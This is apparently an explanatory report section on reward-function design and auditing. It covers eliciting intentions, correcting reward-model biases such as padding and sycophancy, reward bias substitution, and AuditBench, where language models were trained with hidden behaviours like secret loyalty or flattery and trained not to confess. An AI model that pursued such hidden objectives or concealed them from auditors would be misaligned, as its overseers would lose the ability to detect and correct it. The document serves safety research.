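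The dialogue needed only four to six explained examples, but it took about 16 minutes for respect and 18 for the driving dilemmas, longer than the 14 and 12 minutes needed to label all 50 cases. For the dilemmas, 30 labels produced a much better reward function than the dialogue did and would take roughly seven minutes. Dialogue seems most worthwhile when a value is personal and hard to learn from a few labels.

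The conversations also show that a written list of intentions can be incomplete. Most participants combined features with conditions and priorities, and one said that several difficult decisions were based on "vibes". An alignment check should therefore collect people's choices in specific cases as well as their stated principles.

### From a description to a reward

Kwon and colleagues (2023) had already used a language model as a reward function in *Reward Design with Language Models*. Users chose examples of the behaviour they wanted and explained them, and the model then judged new behaviour. Blair and colleagues adapted this method for the version without the dialogue. Anyone can read the instructions for such a reward, but the instructions don't show how the language model applies "respectful" to a new case.

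*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a more recent method that produces a reward people can inspect. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator, and they agree on a small set of measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might be hospital capacity, the share of people in a critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. EARS then invents pairs of outcomes by choosing a value for each feature. A person or a language model picks the better outcome in each pair, and EARS finds feature weights that fit the choices. To keep the choices manageable, the two outcomes differ in at most two features.

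Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave language models written descriptions of a known reward and measured how closely the resulting reward's ranking of 500 trajectories matched the known reward's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. One task was to give insulin to a patient with diabetes while minimising health risks. Given a very detailed description, written by a language model that had seen the true reward's code, a language model that wrote the reward directly scored only 0.21. EARS scored 0.84 when a language model with the same description chose between pairs.

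The description must therefore have contained most of the necessary information, and comparing specific cases brought out more of it than writing a formula did. This is a good reason to turn an explanation into test cases before relying on it. But the advantage didn't appear in every task. On a traffic task that rewarded only speed, direct writing scored 1.00 and EARS scored 0.97. On one that also rewarded safe distances, direct writing scored 0.17 and EARS scored 0.20.

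People made none of the choices in these experiments. Some of the invented outcomes may be physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about them.

### Correcting the reward

Once a test fails, developers can train the reward model on comparisons that target the fault. He et al. did this with the biases that RewardExplainer had identified, such as padding an answer or using more decisive wording than the evidence supports. They took pairs of responses in which people had preferred one, kept the preferred response unchanged, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one to add the bias, for example by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy". They then removed pairs in which the preferred response was no longer better and trained the reward model on the rest.

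The important comparison is with a reward model trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data, since more data of any kind might help. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench, which test whether such tricks mislead a reward model.

| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
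| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

Targeted data gave the best average in every row, but on RewardHackBench ordinary data accounted for more than half of each gain. Targeting made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench for the two weaker reward models. It made little difference for Skywork, whose score on the sycophancy part of RewardHackBench fell from 79.5 to 77.1. General ability, measured by JudgeBench, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell slightly for the other two models.

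These results show that explanations can lead to useful training data. They don't show that using explanations led to better targets than an expert would have chosen, because He and colleagues did not compare the biases they found with a standard list. Users also did not say what they intended. The researchers instead looked for behaviours that seemed unrelated to response quality, and used GPT-5.5 to help filter them. This approach works for padding, but users may disagree about whether a friendly tone is a bias.

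### When a correction moves the problem

A corrected reward can pass these benchmarks and still train a worse policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model using a leading Skywork reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token to discourage long answers. They did four training runs with no penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths.

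| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident and much less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which suggests the penalty was the cause. The policy probably dropped its hedges to save words.

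Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: removing one bias from the reward redirects training towards another feature that is correlated with it. A simplified calculation shows why a benchmark can miss it. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, that the features of the starting policy's responses are normally distributed, and that training penalises moving away from that policy with strength β. If a correction removes a reward of g for each unit of length, the average of another feature changes by

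−g × cov(length, feature) / β

where cov is the covariance between the two features in the starting policy's own responses. Let g and β both be 1. If longer responses tend to be less confident, with a covariance of −0.5, average confidence rises by 0.5. If length and confidence are unrelated, confidence doesn't change. A benchmark made of fixed responses gives the same score in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the starting policy.

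Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. No score that depends only on a fixed distribution of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response. The evaluator can distinguish them by also comparing the policies trained before and after the correction and measuring both true reward and the other features that might change. They recommend doing this with short training runs, or by choosing the highest-scoring of many responses, from at least two different starting policies, and suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

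They found that none of 30 published corrections was reported with all the evidence needed to certify success. Twelve were shown to improve a trained or selected policy, but without the necessary checks on other features. The corrections may well have worked, but they may also have introduced a new bias. The benchmark results for RewardExplainer do not resolve this question either.

A list of features to track can omit features that its writers didn't think of. Developers could find some of these by running the explainer again on the corrected reward, using responses from a newly trained policy. In the length experiment, the explainer might output "favours confident statements", which would give the developers another feature to measure.

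Simple corrections don't work for some biases. *One Bias After Another* describes a method that finds the average difference between a reward model's activations on, for example, long and short correct answers, then removes the direction of that difference from the activations. The method reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, and it reduced position bias in some of the models. Average accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point.

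Sycophancy was harder to correct. Even when a reward model ranked the correct answer first without a user's suggestion, it favoured a wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other trade-offs. An explanation such as "favours agreeing with the user" would therefore be true but would suggest the wrong repair. Tests need to include both correct and incorrect user suggestions.

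Developers can also overcorrect. An older reward model in the study favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

### Searching for hidden objectives

An alignment check depends on someone noticing what the reward or the trained system favours. Auditing experiments plant an objective and measure how often investigators find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with teams of researchers. Later work replaced the teams with a language model so the search could be repeated many times.

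In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers also trained every version not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if a language model judged any guess correct, which is a generous standard.

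| What the investigator could use | Access required | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Chat with control of the standing instructions | 35.5% |
| Chat plus records from Petri, an automated auditing program | Many conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Chat plus one special prompting method | Control of the exact text the model continues | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same methods, with a second language model writing many varied prompts | The same | 51.6% to 58.0% |
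| Chat plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | The model's internals | 22.3% |

The special prompting methods were writing the start of the model's answer, having the model continue as if it were the user, and having it continue plain text outside any conversation. They helped only when another language model supplied a wide range of prompts. Tools that read or changed activations, which require more access to the model, helped with some of the easier versions, but the best results came without them.

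The results also depended heavily on how the model was trained. The best tool found over 80% of the behaviours learned from documents. Its advantage over ordinary chat was much smaller for behaviours learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared when the model also had the stronger training against confessing. A policy that picks up an unwanted objective from a faulty reward learns from behaviour rather than a description, so the harder cases are probably a better guide to how well the tool would work on it.

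Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools revealing good evidence did not always help the investigator. It sometimes underused a tool, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into the right guess. A developer could likewise fail to benefit from an accurate explanation that appears among twenty irrelevant ones.

These audits examined trained language models, not reward functions. Reward functions should be easier to audit in one respect, because they return a number for any input, while a language model can refuse to answer. But investigators still have to try the right inputs, and varied prompts will probably help here too.

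### Whose intentions count

The procedure is harder when people want different things. In Blair and colleagues' study, the 21 participants who judged respect used 12 different features between them. One considered only whether the agent stayed in its own part of the orchard, while others used seven features. Agreement on the labels was only fair (a kappa of 0.336, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which explains why the network that learned from everyone did no better than guessing, despite having 21 times as much data as each personal network. People agreed more about the driving dilemmas, and a shared reward worked well there.

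Averaging can hide such disagreements. If three users give response X scores of 9, 9 and 0, and response Y scores of 5, 5 and 5, X has the higher average (6 against 5), but Y is better for the least satisfied user. A reward model trained on pooled choices would probably favour X, even though nobody decided that the third user's objection should count for less. With separate rewards for each user, the developers have to choose a rule, such as maximising the average or the lowest score, and other people can question it. Both of these rules require scores that are comparable between users, since one person's 9 may mean no more than another's 5.

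Blair and colleagues leave the choice of rule open and point to social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. An alignment check can at least record who wanted which response in each test. If one group's tests pass and another's fail, more data from the same people won't resolve the conflict, and the developers must choose between separate rewards and a compromise.

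The wording of an explanation affects whether people notice that they disagree. All 21 participants could accept the explanation "favours respectful behaviour", but "penalises entering another agent's orchard, even to collect rubbish" would give them a specific rule to disagree about.
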